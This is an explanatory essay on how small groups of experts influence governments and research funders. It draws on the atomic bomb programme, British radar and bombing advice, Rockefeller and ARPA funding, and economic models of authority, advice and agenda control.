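# How small groups of experts influence institutions and research agendas

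## What it means for a few experts to steer an institution

Governments, companies, universities and regulators rely on specialists for decisions that their leaders cannot judge alone. Occasionally, a few of those specialists change the course of an institution or field. A few physicists might persuade a government to start a weapons programme, or a handful of funding officers might decide what a generation of researchers will study. At other times, experts with the same standing and a better argument have no influence. Political scientists, economists and sociologists of science have all studied this influence, mostly in separate literatures. It is especially important for dangerous technologies, because few people understand them in the early years, when decisions are often still easy to change.

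An *insider* is a person whose job, access or standing lets them affect an institution's decisions from within, such as a staff scientist who briefs a minister every week. Insiders often lack the final say. *Formal authority* is the recognised right to make a decision, while *real authority* is actual control over it, often held by whoever has the information. For example, a hospital board has the formal authority to buy a scanner, but if its members sign whatever the head of radiology recommends, she has the real authority. *Agenda setting* means deciding which questions and options an institution considers. An official who asks ministers to choose between two reactor designs, for instance, has removed the option of building neither. A *gatekeeper* is someone whose approval other people need for money, publication, a post or entry to a field, such as a journal editor who decides which papers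 appear. *Capture* occurs when an expert body or regulator comes to favour the interests of those it should judge, as when an aircraft inspector who hopes for a job with the manufacturer passes its planes too readily.

Influence of this kind draws on scarce knowledge, position, control of money, reputation, and the ability to withhold work. The early history of the atomic bomb includes all five. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus by neutrons. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of a neutron chain reaction five years earlier, saw at once that fission might lead to a bomb, and for a few weeks that knowledge was scarce. He was not famous enough to reach President Franklin Roosevelt on his own, so he drafted a letter and Albert Einstein signed it. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who chaired the National Defense Research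 Committee from June 1940, had a position that let him take proposals directly to the president. The pace of the work depended on money. Scientific advisers estimated in June 1940 that the next experiments with uranium and carbon would need about $140,000, but the contract that Columbia University signed for them in November was worth $40,000, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the project.

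Withholding research works only if others withhold theirs too. In the spring of 1939, Szilard's circle tried to stop physicists from publishing on fission. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot, who had a first-rate laboratory in France, refused. His refusal was enough to end the attempt, and papers kept appearing for about another year. In 1940, American journal editors began sending papers they were unsure about publishing to a committee of scientists. This arrangement was also voluntary, and it lasted until the end of the war.

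### How to tell whether experts changed anything

Influence here means *counterfactual influence*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so claims of influence have to be inferred, and they tend to overstate the experts' role.

People remember cases of expert influence because they succeeded. Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, lists sixteen people, from Szilard to President Truman, whose actions seem to have changed how soon the bomb was built, whether a national programme succeeded or how governments used the weapon. He rightly warns that the list is biased towards people who turned out to have large effects, so it is a poor guide to how much a concerned and dedicated person could expect to achieve. A fair estimate would also need to include the memoranda that nobody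 answered, which histories cover in far less detail.

Another reason is that several people often reach the same result at once. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a long list of such cases in 1922, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Robert Merton later argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries credited to one person look solitary only because rivals dropped their work once someone else had published. Once news of fission was out, as Ord recounts, Enrico Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each independently saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week, so removing any one of them would have changed very little.

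Some ideas are much less replaceable than others. A uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, because in a slow-neutron design the heat drives the uranium apart before most of it has reacted. Although the step looks small in hindsight, Ord reports that the American programme missed it for two years, until the British pointed it out, and that the Germans probably never took it. Multiple discovery therefore needs checking case by case, and citing Merton's general argument does not refute a claim that particular people mattered.

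Leaders also cite experts to justify what they have already decided or done. After Hiroshima, the US government inserted copies of Einstein's letter into many early copies of the Smyth Report. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014), reads this as self-justification, since people could hardly object to the bomb if a famous pacifist had thought it necessary. Part of the letter's reputation as the origin of the bomb comes from officials who had a reason to promote it.

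Four checks follow from these errors. The first is what would have happened without the experts, especially whether somebody else was about to do the same thing. The second is who opposed the decision, because advisers who persuaded a reluctant leader have a stronger claim to influence than those who told him what he wanted to hear. The third is whether the institution changed course soon after the advice and before some other cause could explain the change. The fourth is whether similar groups, with comparable standing and arguments, failed elsewhere. If they did, expertise and access cannot fully explain the success.

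### The Szilard–Einstein letter and the MAUD report

The Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020) and the Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) both give the usual account, in which Einstein's letter of August 1939 led to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

Einstein's request was modest. In the letter reprinted in *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997), he suggests that the president entrust someone, perhaps in an unofficial role, with keeping government departments informed, looking after the supply of uranium ore, and raising money from private donors for university experiments. He calls a uranium bomb conceivable, though possibly too heavy for an aircraft. The economist and banker Alexander Sachs took the matter to Roosevelt in October 1939, and the president set up a small Advisory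 Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the Bureau of Standards.

Very little followed. By February 1940 the Army and Navy had transferred $6,000 for materials. By November 1941, two years after the committee's first meeting, the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth a total of about $300,000, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million. Earlier that year, Wellerstein writes, the committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible in theory but unlikely to be built soon.

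The British had reached a different answer. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a fairly small quantity of uranium-235, the rare isotope that fissions readily, could explode with enormous force. They thought others could do the same work. In a passage quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, they point out that all the theoretical data were published and that Germany might well be building the weapon already. A British committee, later codenamed MAUD, took up the problem that April. According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, the committee's July 1941 report estimated the necessary mass at ten kilograms and concluded that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, which might be ready in about two years. The report gave American officials a plan from scientists whom Bush and Roosevelt trusted.

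The timing of the American decision fits the MAUD report's influence far better than the letter's. Bush had a draft of the report in July 1941. On 9 October he took the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to move fast but to stop short of production, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. On 6 December, the Smyth Report records, Bush's deputy James Conant announced an "all out" effort. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day, so America's entry into the war cannot explain the decision, although it must explain some of the urgency afterwards (Roosevelt gave written approval only in January 1942). According to Ord, the United States spent about $15 million in the first three years of its atomic effort and $1.8 billion in the next three.

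The case for a bomb also won over men who had resisted it. The Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014) records Conant's admission in September 1941 that he had wanted the uranium project "put in wraps for the duration of the war". A plan for a definite weapon changed his mind. Ord counts Bush too among those who had held the work back. In October 1939, by contrast, Roosevelt gave up almost nothing by appointing a committee, so his agreement is weak evidence that the letter had influenced him much.

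Stefano Ruzza, in *Dawn of a Thousand Sun*, argues that even without the letter, some such appeal was bound to reach the president. Szilard and Einstein had also tried to recruit the aviator Charles Lindbergh as a courier, and Szilard might have found another signatory, perhaps Fermi. This argument is persuasive, but it shows only that Einstein and Sachs were replaceable. It still assumes a determined Szilard, whereas the question here is whether there would have been a committee without anyone in the group. The evidence for that is thinner. Fermi had briefed the Navy in March 1939, months before the letter, and the Navy had only asked to hear more. By the end of the year, laboratories at Berkeley, Columbia, Princeton and Minnesota were each studying uranium on their own, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Early Government Support* (2014). Wellerstein thinks a committee might have arisen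 anyway, and doubts that the Manhattan Project needed one. Ord credits Szilard and his friends with the largest part in bringing the government in, and the official history by the Department of Energy (2010) calls Roosevelt's approval the first decision among many. These judgements are compatible, because the later decisions need not have depended on the first.

The strongest remaining case for the letter's influence concerns plutonium, the other material the Americans used to build bombs. The MAUD scientists dismissed plutonium, but Briggs's committee had supported work from the beginning on uranium and graphite, which together can form a reactor that makes it. If the letter brought that work forward by some months, it may have helped one of the two routes to a bomb, though Bush's organisation might have paid for the work anyway.

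The same scepticism applies to the British. New measurements of uranium-235 were already making American physicists more hopeful in the summer of 1941, and a review committee of the National Academy of Sciences, which had not seen the British report, reached a similar if more cautious conclusion that November. The committee was not fully independent, since Bush had set its questions partly to check the British result. Perhaps the Americans would have built a bomb without the British, but later. Wellerstein thinks it unlikely that they would have had one by the summer of 1945, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that they would have had one during the war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave mixed testimony. He called British help "helpful but not vital" but also said that without British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima.

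In the MAUD story, Mark Oliphant probably did more to rouse other scientists than to inform Bush, who took the decision to Roosevelt. Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to Washington in 1941 to find out why nobody had replied. According to the Nuclear Museum, he discovered that Briggs had put the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee, which shows how much one official can obstruct by holding on to a document. Oliphant then alerted the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence, who pressed for action along with other scientists. The message reached Bush through Lawrence, but Bush already had a draft through his own liaison office in London.

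The physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin in April 1942, and Ruzza believes that his letter accelerated the Soviet programme, which by Ord's count had about twenty scientists a year later. A physicist's letter to a head of government could evidently start work on a small scale in two very different states, but it did not guarantee any further influence. Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, in the report reviewed in *Linkpost: The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, argue that Szilard and his colleagues later failed to influence the use of the bomb despite their prestige, expertise and access to those in charge.

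On this evidence, the letter opened a channel to the government but had little effect, possibly none, on when the bomb arrived. The MAUD report, which grew out of a memorandum by two men, had a large effect on the timing. A few experts did steer the American programme, but the popular account credits the wrong ones.

### What counts as safety-relevant work

Safety-relevant work here means work intended to prevent serious harm from a technology, such as a reactor, a pathogen or an AI system. It includes calculations, experiments, inspection, rule-writing, and decisions to delay or to keep a result secret. The definition depends on the work's purpose because its effects are often disputed for decades. Szilard, for example, tried to prevent a German monopoly on the atomic bomb by urging another country to pursue the same weapon. Ord concludes that the atomic scientists as a group showed real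 foresight but did not obviously do good overall.

In a plainer case, Edward Teller noticed in the summer of 1942 that the heat of a nuclear explosion might in theory ignite the atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton, and the physicists calculated until they were satisfied that it could not happen. They were right, but wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb to be possible. Ord compares this with the Castle Bravo test of 1954. The scientists at Los Alamos had more knowledge and more time for that test, but they misjudged the behaviour of one lithium isotope, and the bomb exploded with three times the force they had predicted.

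## Why those in charge follow the experts who inform them

When Vannevar Bush took the British findings on uranium to Roosevelt in October 1941, the president could not check the physics himself and had to decide how far to trust the people who could. Ministers, generals and company directors are often in the same position. A leader may defer to an adviser who knows more, discount advice from someone who wants a different result, or accept a proposal because the only alternative is worse. Economists and political scientists have built a model of each case.

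### Real authority and the busy superior

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, study a superior who has the formal right to choose a project and a subordinate who investigates the options. At the start, neither can tell the projects apart, and some would be disastrous, so a person who learns nothing more would rather do nothing than guess. Each decides how much effort to spend on finding out. The superior learns the facts with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.

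If the superior learns the facts, she picks her own favourite project, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate learns them, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing. If neither learns them, no project goes ahead. If E is the probability that the superior learns the facts and e is the probability that the subordinate does, he makes the decision in practice with probability (1 − E)e. When E is 0.6 and e is 0.5, he makes one decision in five. If other work reduces E to 0.2 and his effort stays the same, he makes two in five.

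The subordinate will try harder when his superior is overloaded, because she then seldom overrules him and his research is less likely to go to waste. How much harder depends on how burdensome he finds the effort. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that e = 1 − E and that the superior's favourite project is worth 100 to her. The value to her of the subordinate's favourite project depends on how closely their aims agree.

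| | Attentive superior (E = 0.6, e = 0.4) | Overloaded superior (E = 0.2, e = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the subordinate in effect decides | 16% | 64% |
| Her expected gain if his favourite is worth 90 to her | 74.4 | 77.6 |
| Her expected gain if his favourite is worth 30 to her | 64.8 | 39.2 |

A person in charge does better by knowing less when her aims are close to those of the expert who informs her, even before counting the effort she saves. But overload leaves her much worse off if their aims differ.

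A subordinate has little reason to believe a superior who promises not to interfere, because she would want to overrule him once she knew of a better project. Overload makes the promise credible because she has no time to look for one. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm in their model always does best with so many subordinates that one more would lower profits if everybody's effort stayed the same. They also consider whether the superior could play golf instead, and conclude that nobody could count on her to keep playing. The argument explains why a firm might choose to overload its managers, but it is less convincing for a wartime prime minister, who is overloaded whether or not he chooses to be.

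Urgency has a similar effect. The less time a superior has before a decision loses its value, the sooner she approves what is in front of her. A subordinate may also have reason to withhold background information that would make her own enquiries easier. Suppose her favourite project would give him 30% of what he would get from his own, and he has an 80% chance of finding his own. He then gains by saying nothing, but he would tell her if their aims were closer.

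### How much an adviser can credibly say

An adviser who does speak may exaggerate. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, ask how much a listener can learn from an adviser who knows the truth but has different aims. In the simplest version of their model, the adviser faces no penalty for lying and the listener cannot check what the adviser says.

In a simple model, a minister decides what share of an air budget to spend on bombers. The right share could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The minister wants to choose the right share, while her adviser wants her to choose a share that is higher by an amount b. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and their own ideal. If she believed his exact figures, he would add b to all of them. She would learn to subtract it, he would add more, and soon his figures would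 give her no information.

Vaguer advice can still be credible. Suppose the adviser reports only that the right share is "low", "medium" or "high", and the minister chooses the middle of the range that word covers. The adviser will report honestly only if he is indifferent between two neighbouring words when the right share lies exactly on the boundary between them. Because he wants a share slightly higher than the right one, by an amount b, each range must be 4b wider than the one below it. With N words, the extra widths add up to 2N(N − 1)b, which must be less than 1 because the lowest range needs some width too.

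If b is 1/20, the formula gives 0.6 for three words and 1.2 for four. The result must be below 1, so the bomber enthusiast can convey at most three distinct messages. "Low" means that bombers deserve up to about 13% of the budget, "medium" means about 13% to 47%, and "high" means anything above that. The minister spends about 7%, 30% or 73% on bombers in response. The lowest range is the narrowest because a bomber enthusiast is easy to believe when he admits that bombers deserve little money. If b is 1/4, even two words give exactly 1, so the minister learns nothing from him and spends half the budget on bombers whatever he says.

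These are upper limits, since there is always another equilibrium in which the decision-maker ignores the expert and he has no reason to speak carefully. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but their corrected proof shows that the theorem still holds.

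The quantity b measures how far the adviser's preferences are from the listener's, not how far either person's are from the public interest. If both strongly favor bombers, they can exchange exact figures and the taxpayer may still lose.

A leader's suspicion can also improve what an expert studies. Deimen and Szalay (2017) consider an expert who chooses which facts to learn. If the leader delegates the decision to him, the expert learns what serves his own aims. If she keeps it, she will discount advice based on such information, so he may do better by learning things that are equally useful to both of them. When he does, she is better off taking his advice than delegating. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, a superior who keeps control gets less effort from her subordinate. The results differ mainly because Aghion and Tirole model how hard the expert works, while Deimen and Szalay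 model what he works on. A leader should therefore give up some control if she worries that her experts are lazy, but she has reason to keep the decision if she worries that they are answering the wrong question.

### Control over the proposal

Even a fully informed decision-maker can lose out to whoever writes the proposal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses public votes in which an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level fixed by law.

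Suppose the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side, wants to spend 50, and the official wants to spend 90. If the official's proposal fails, spending stays at the status quo of 20. The voter will accept any budget at least as close to 50 as 20 is, so the official proposes 80 and wins. The official can get more when the status quo is worse for the voter. If it were 40, the highest acceptable budget would be 60, and if it were 10 or lower, the official would get the full 90.

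Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing this on school budgets in Oregon, and were still preparing the test when they published. A formula using a district's 1916 tax base set how much it could levy without a vote. In many districts that base was so small that rejecting the budget left them with almost nothing. Other things being equal, those districts would be expected to spend more. Romer and Rosenthal also warned that "zero-base" budgeting, in which a programme starts each review with nothing, could raise spending on programmes that legislators could not bear to lose.

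A minister is in a stronger position than these voters because she can send the paper back and ask for another option. The proposer's advantage depends on the minister having no time to do that or nobody else to ask. Engineers who write the first draft of a technical standard can benefit in the same way if the committee has no other draft. Romer and Rosenthal did not settle how much of the advantage would remain if several people competed to make the proposal.

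### Tizard, Lindemann and radar

The best-known story about scientific advice in Britain is about two scientists who wanted the same government to listen to them. C. P. Snow, a novelist and physicist who had helped choose scientists for war research, told it at Harvard in 1960 and published it in 1961 as *Science and Government*. He argued that in every advanced industrial society a handful of men make life-and-death choices in secret, often without understanding what they are choosing.

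In the mid-1930s Britain had little defence against bombers. The Air Ministry set up a small committee under Henry Tizard, a chemist and former senior civil servant who ran Imperial College in London. According to Snow (1960), in *Godkin Lecture Series at Harvard University; Lecture #1*, Tizard insisted on choosing his own colleagues, including the physiologist A. V. Hill and the physicist Patrick Blackett, who both had military experience. The committee gave priority to radar, which finds aircraft by bouncing radio waves off them, and began preparing officers to use it long before anyone had proved that it would work in war.

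Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist, had been Tizard's friend since they were students in Berlin. He was also close to Winston Churchill, who was then out of office and attacking the government over its defences. The government offered Churchill a seat on a separate committee overseeing air defence. He accepted on condition that he could keep criticising the government in public and that Lindemann joined Tizard's committee. Lindemann arrived in July 1935 and, on Snow's account, denounced the priority given to radar almost at once. According to the summary of Snow (1961) in *The Policy Clash*, he preferred infra-red detection and "aerial mines".

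Lindemann also took the argument outside the committee. In a letter among Churchill's papers, *Lindemann clashes with the Air Defence Research Committee*, Tizard complains that Churchill had attacked the committee in writing because of Lindemann's criticisms, without first asking for Tizard's view. Hill and Blackett resigned in 1936, the Air Ministry re-formed the committee without Lindemann, and radar kept its priority.

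Aghion and Tirole's model fits the first part of this story well. Ministers knew little about radio, the committee knew a great deal, and the committee's judgement became policy. But Lindemann was a trained physicist too, so the gap in knowledge between scientists and ministers cannot explain why Tizard won. An expert gains real authority by informing someone who already has formal authority, and Tizard had the confidence of the civil servants and officers who controlled the work. Lindemann had the confidence of Churchill, who had no such control until he became prime minister in 1940. Lindemann then became chief scientific adviser and Tizard lost his post, though neither man's knowledge of air defence had changed much.

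Snow's version also makes the early decision to fund radar look more like an act of faith than it was. Hugh Dowding, who controlled the Royal Air Force's research money, asked for a demonstration before he would pay for development. In February 1935, near Daventry, Robert Watson-Watt's team detected a bomber by the radio waves it reflected. The test did not prove that a chain of radar stations would work, but it gave Dowding evidence beyond the scientists' word.

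Lindemann's admirers have told the radar story very differently. Churchill's biographer William Manchester called radar Lindemann's "great mission in the 1930s", but *Whose Radar?* (2025), a reader's letter in American Heritage, objects that this is misleading about his part in it. Tizard's complaint shows that Lindemann was a damaging colleague, but not whether he opposed radar itself or only the committee's priorities.

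### The bombing estimate of 1942

By 1942 Lindemann, now Lord Cherwell, had constant access to the prime minister. His notes to Churchill often came with a recommendation or a draft for Churchill to sign and send to the minister concerned, according to a catalogue of Lindemann's papers by the Centre for Scientific Archives. Churchill could rewrite a draft, but signing it took less time, so this arrangement gave Lindemann some of the proposer's power in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

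On 30 March 1942, Lindemann sent Churchill a paper on bombing German cities. The government was then debating whether to cut the Royal Air Force's share of resources in favour of the Army and Navy, according to Time.Graphics' *The Cherwell Memorandum*. Lindemann used evidence from German raids on Britain to estimate that a sustained campaign could drive about a third of the German population from their homes.

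In Snow's book, Tizard concludes that the estimate of destroyed houses is five times too high, and Blackett, working separately, concludes that it is six times too high. The survey after the war found that it was ten times too high, according to *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960), The Harvard Crimson's report of Snow's second lecture. Snow told his audience that the two men's opponents had treated them almost as heretics and that "Tizard was actually called a defeatist." Tizard later argued that Britain had used more manpower and resources on the bombing than Germany lost from the damage.

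Historians have challenged the importance that Snow gave to this paper. On 14 February, more than six weeks before Lindemann wrote it, the Air Ministry had ordered attacks on German cities, so he cannot have originated the policy. The paper may still have helped the bombers keep their share of aircraft and factories, which was in dispute that spring. In *Frederick Lindemann*, the Churchill specialist Langworth objects more broadly to crediting one friend of Churchill's with so much influence, and points out that Churchill's government also heard from Tizard, Blackett, Solly Zuckerman and J. D. Bernal. Langworth is right that Lindemann was not the only adviser, but that does not show that Churchill gave Lindemann's critics equal weight.

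Snow worked largely from Tizard's papers, admired Tizard, and said openly that he thought Lindemann wrong on both radar and bombing. He also called the story a parable. In The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, the historian Lisa Jardine reads *Science and Government* as an urgent appeal to those shaping post-war policy, at a time when few people in government had any scientific training. All this encourages a version with one hero and one villain, but it doesn't make the arithmetic wrong. Speakers at a conference whose proceedings the RAF Museum published were still debating decades later whether the bombing campaign as a whole was worthwhile, which is a separate and much larger question.

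Crawford and Sobel's model is misleading here if Lindemann is seen simply as an adviser who inflated a number. Churchill knew that Lindemann favoured bombing and, had their aims differed, should have discounted the estimate heavily, but there is little sign that he did. One plausible reason is that Churchill also wanted a bombing offensive, so b, the gap between their aims, was small. Another is that Lindemann believed his own figure. In the model, the adviser knows the truth and chooses how much of it to reveal, so the model doesn't cover an adviser who is sincerely wrong. A leader who shares the adviser's enthusiasm will find such a mistake harder to catch, because he sees no reason to be suspicious.

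The bombers also benefited from a lack of good alternatives. Britain could not yet invade occupied Europe and had few other ways to strike Germany directly. That resembles the bad status quo in Romer and Rosenthal's model. But Lindemann did not control the agenda. Tizard and Blackett proposed using more aircraft against German submarines, and the bombers still kept their priority.

### Reputation, rival advisers and checks

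In their basic form, all three models describe a single decision, but an adviser who exaggerates today may find that nobody believes him next year. Aghion and Tirole sketch how a superior might build a reputation for intervening only in important matters, but an adviser's reputation depends on how soon events test his claims. Radar operators could see within months whether a set detected aircraft, but nobody could properly count destroyed German houses until the war was over, when it was too late to change how much influence Lindemann's estimate had.

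Rival advisers help most when they have different biases and the leader can compare their evidence. Experts abroad can also serve as rivals, as the MAUD committee did when American scientists doubted that a bomb was practical. But Tizard and Blackett lost to Lindemann even though they roughly agreed with each other. A leader who cannot follow a technical dispute may fall back on personal trust, and Churchill had trusted Lindemann since the 1920s. Snow saw a danger in what he called a "solitary scientific overlord", a phrase Naughton quotes in *The culture crosser* from a discussion of Snow's lectures. A second adviser does little to reduce that danger if everyone knows whom the prime minister will believe.

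Checking an adviser's claims informs the leader and also affects what the adviser chooses to say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with models in which advisers can withhold facts but cannot lie about them, because the listener can verify whatever they disclose. In such models a sensible leader treats silence as a bad sign, which pushes advisers to reveal more. Dowding could check claims in this way, since the equipment either detected an aircraft or did not. So could Bush in 1941, when he had American scientists examine the uranium problem independently.

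The 1942 estimate was harder to verify. That spring the Cabinet asked a High Court judge, John Singleton, to review the competing claims about bombing. He was independent of both sides, but he was hardly better able than the ministers to work out how many houses a ton of bombs would destroy.

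## Choosing people and projects to fund

Tizard and Lindemann had to persuade ministers to act. A funding officer with a budget has less persuading to do, because the officer can start a project while people are still arguing about its merits. A *programme manager* is a funding officer who chooses, shapes and ends research projects. Most public agencies rely instead on *peer review*, in which outside experts score each proposal and the agency funds the highest-scoring ones.

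### From finding a problem to ending a project

The US Department of Energy opened the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) in 2009, modeled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) describes how ARPA-E's managers work, based on agency records and nine staff interviews.

ARPA-E hires scientists and engineers as programme managers for three-year terms, so they don't need to make safe choices to protect a career at the agency. Each manager looks for a technical problem that other funders have neglected and sets a target for solving it. For example, a 2010 programme on electric-car batteries asked for battery systems costing $250 or less per kilowatt-hour, when lithium-ion systems typically cost $800 to $1,200. The programme had a budget of $35 million and funded ten teams.

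Applicants send a short concept paper, and the agency encourages some of them to write a full proposal. Outside experts score the full proposals, the applicants reply to the experts' comments, and the manager recommends to the agency's director which proposals to fund. According to the staff, the director nearly always agrees. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the director has formal authority and the manager has most of the real authority.

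Managers also want projects that work well as a set. The battery programme backed new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium to improve the odds that at least one would reach the target. An outside reviewer who reads only a few proposals cannot judge the set as a whole.

Once a team has agreed its milestones, the manager can extend, cut or end the project. A team that makes no progress may lose its funding quickly, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that managers changed projects often, especially their timetables, and reacted more to poor results than to good ones. Projects that managers had cut back produced less than others that ended up the same size. This suggests that managers could recognise weak projects, although losing money partway through may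 also have reduced their output.

Peer review of grant proposals began as a way to help managers decide. In the 1940s, a grants officer at the US Office of Naval Research who was unsure about a proposal would mail it to a colleague and then telephone for a second opinion. Political pressure later shifted more of the decision to the reviewers.

A review panel and a manager can choose different proposals even when they read the same reviews. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 5, 5 and 1 out of 5, and give another 4, 4 and 4. The first averages 3.7, so a panel that ranks by average will prefer the second. A manager may decide that the reviewer who gave a 1 misunderstood the idea, and fund the first. But that reviewer may be the only one who noticed a fatal flaw. A manager who relies on personal judgement can favour friends or let one blind spot affect a whole programme, and rejected applicants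 may find the decision hard to challenge. Defenders of peer review value its resistance to corruption and political influence.

The evidence on how well reviewers predict success is mixed. One analysis of nearly thirty years of grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, found that grants with better scores led to more papers and citations. A later analysis of the same data found this pattern only near the top of the scale. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers tend to give novel proposals lower scores, and this tendency is the main argument for letting someone overrule them.

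### Warren Weaver and molecular biology

In the 1920s the Rockefeller family's charities paid mostly for university buildings and endowments, and let the universities decide what to study. One charity, the International Education Board, spent $16 million on the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929, but only 1.6% went directly to research, according to the historian Kohler in *The Management of Science*. The trustees of the Rockefeller Foundation feared that the public would accuse them of dictating to scientists.

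Warren Weaver, a former chair of mathematics at the University of Wisconsin, took over the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division in 1932. He had about $2 million a year to spend on science worldwide. This was too little to have much effect if he spread it thinly, so he concentrated on bringing tools from physics and chemistry, such as the ultracentrifuge and X-ray crystallography, into biology. In 1938 he coined the term "molecular biology". By the end of 1958 the programme had committed $88.3 million, about a third of it to agriculture (Weaver 1958, *A Quarter Century in the Natural Sciences*).

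Weaver, whom Kohler calls a "manager of science", set priorities for a large area of research, suggested specific projects and looked for people to carry them out. The trustees still had to approve each grant, but their officers could come close to promising one. In a cautious reply to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, the Rockefeller Foundation (1953) wrote that Weaver's division "would be prepared to recommend to our Trustees a further grant for you".

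Geneticists and embryologists were already hoping for chemical explanations of life when Weaver proposed his idea, and physicists such as Niels Bohr expected a revolution in biology. Weaver's first plan also covered earth science, psychology and several branches of physics, but the Foundation's president, Max Mason, removed most of them. According to Kohler, Weaver's advantage was that he had no training in a biological discipline, so he thought about problems that cut across departments.

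In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am argued that accounts of this kind give Weaver too much credit. In her view, the Foundation mostly moved established physical techniques into biology, through scientists who already had good reputations, and it turned down a more original plan for an institute in Cambridge from a group around the biochemist Joseph Needham. Several historians disputed her account. Her criticism is hard to dismiss, because a funder that backs eminent scientists can expect some of them to succeed whether or not its money makes a difference. The Rockefeller Archive Center credits the Foundation with setting the stage for molecular biology, but the centre looks after the Foundation's papers, so it is hardly neutral. Kohler makes a convincing case that Weaver changed how a major funder chose its projects, but it is much less certain how much sooner molecular biology arrived as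 a result.

Some people objected when a committee under the trustee Raymond Fosdick reviewed the Foundation's work in 1934. One trustee wanted to spend much of the money on studying crime, and Henry Dakin, a biochemist whom the committee consulted, asked for less planning and more "scientific opportunism". Fosdick kept the policy but warned that "the possession of funds carries with it power to establish trends", and that universities would suddenly become enthusiastic about whatever subject a foundation announced.

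A manager who funds a field can also bring their own assumptions into it. Earlier that year, Weaver had asked the trustees whether genetics might one day make it possible to breed "superior men".

### Interactive computing and neural networks

In October 1962 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider joined ARPA (now DARPA) to run its research on military command and control. Before he funded anything, he set the agenda by redefining the problem as how to let people work with a computer directly. At the time, most users handed in a stack of punched cards and came back later for the results.

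Licklider had almost no staff and did not use review panels. He backed groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie Tech and elsewhere, often led by people he already knew. His first large grant to MIT, about $2 million in 1963, funded Project MAC. He left the following year, but his successors Ivan Sutherland and Robert Taylor shared his aims and kept funding much the same community. In 1969 the office connected four of its sites to form ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

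Others were working on interactive computing before Licklider began funding it at ARPA. MIT had demonstrated a time-sharing system, which lets several people use one machine at once, in 1961, and Douglas Engelbart was already designing interactive tools in California. ARPA provided steady funding for years, on a larger scale. Someone would have developed interactive computing without Licklider, but a different manager could easily have spent the same budget on ordinary military data systems.

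CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, spent far less. In 2004 it started a programme under Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto. Its members, who included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, worked on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units. Most AI researchers had lost interest in the approach. The programme cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year and mainly helped a small, scattered group meet regularly and compare results.

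In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the large technology companies soon adopted their methods. The winning network relied on graphics processors and on more than a million labelled photographs collected by Fei-Fei Li's team, neither of which came from the CIFAR programme that often gets credit for this success. The network also did not need the layer-by-layer training method that had made Hinton's group well known in 2006. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had already won image-recognition contests in 2011 with networks trained on graphics processors. CIFAR probably helped a few people keep working on neural networks while they were unfashionable, which may have brought the breakthrough forward, but neural networks would probably have survived without it.

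### Two programmes that missed their aims

Small groups with firm ideas have also led expensive failures. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason by logic. Its research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, started with about forty young researchers, most on loan from electronics firms. The project spent about ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million. Its machines worked, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few people wanted specialised ones.

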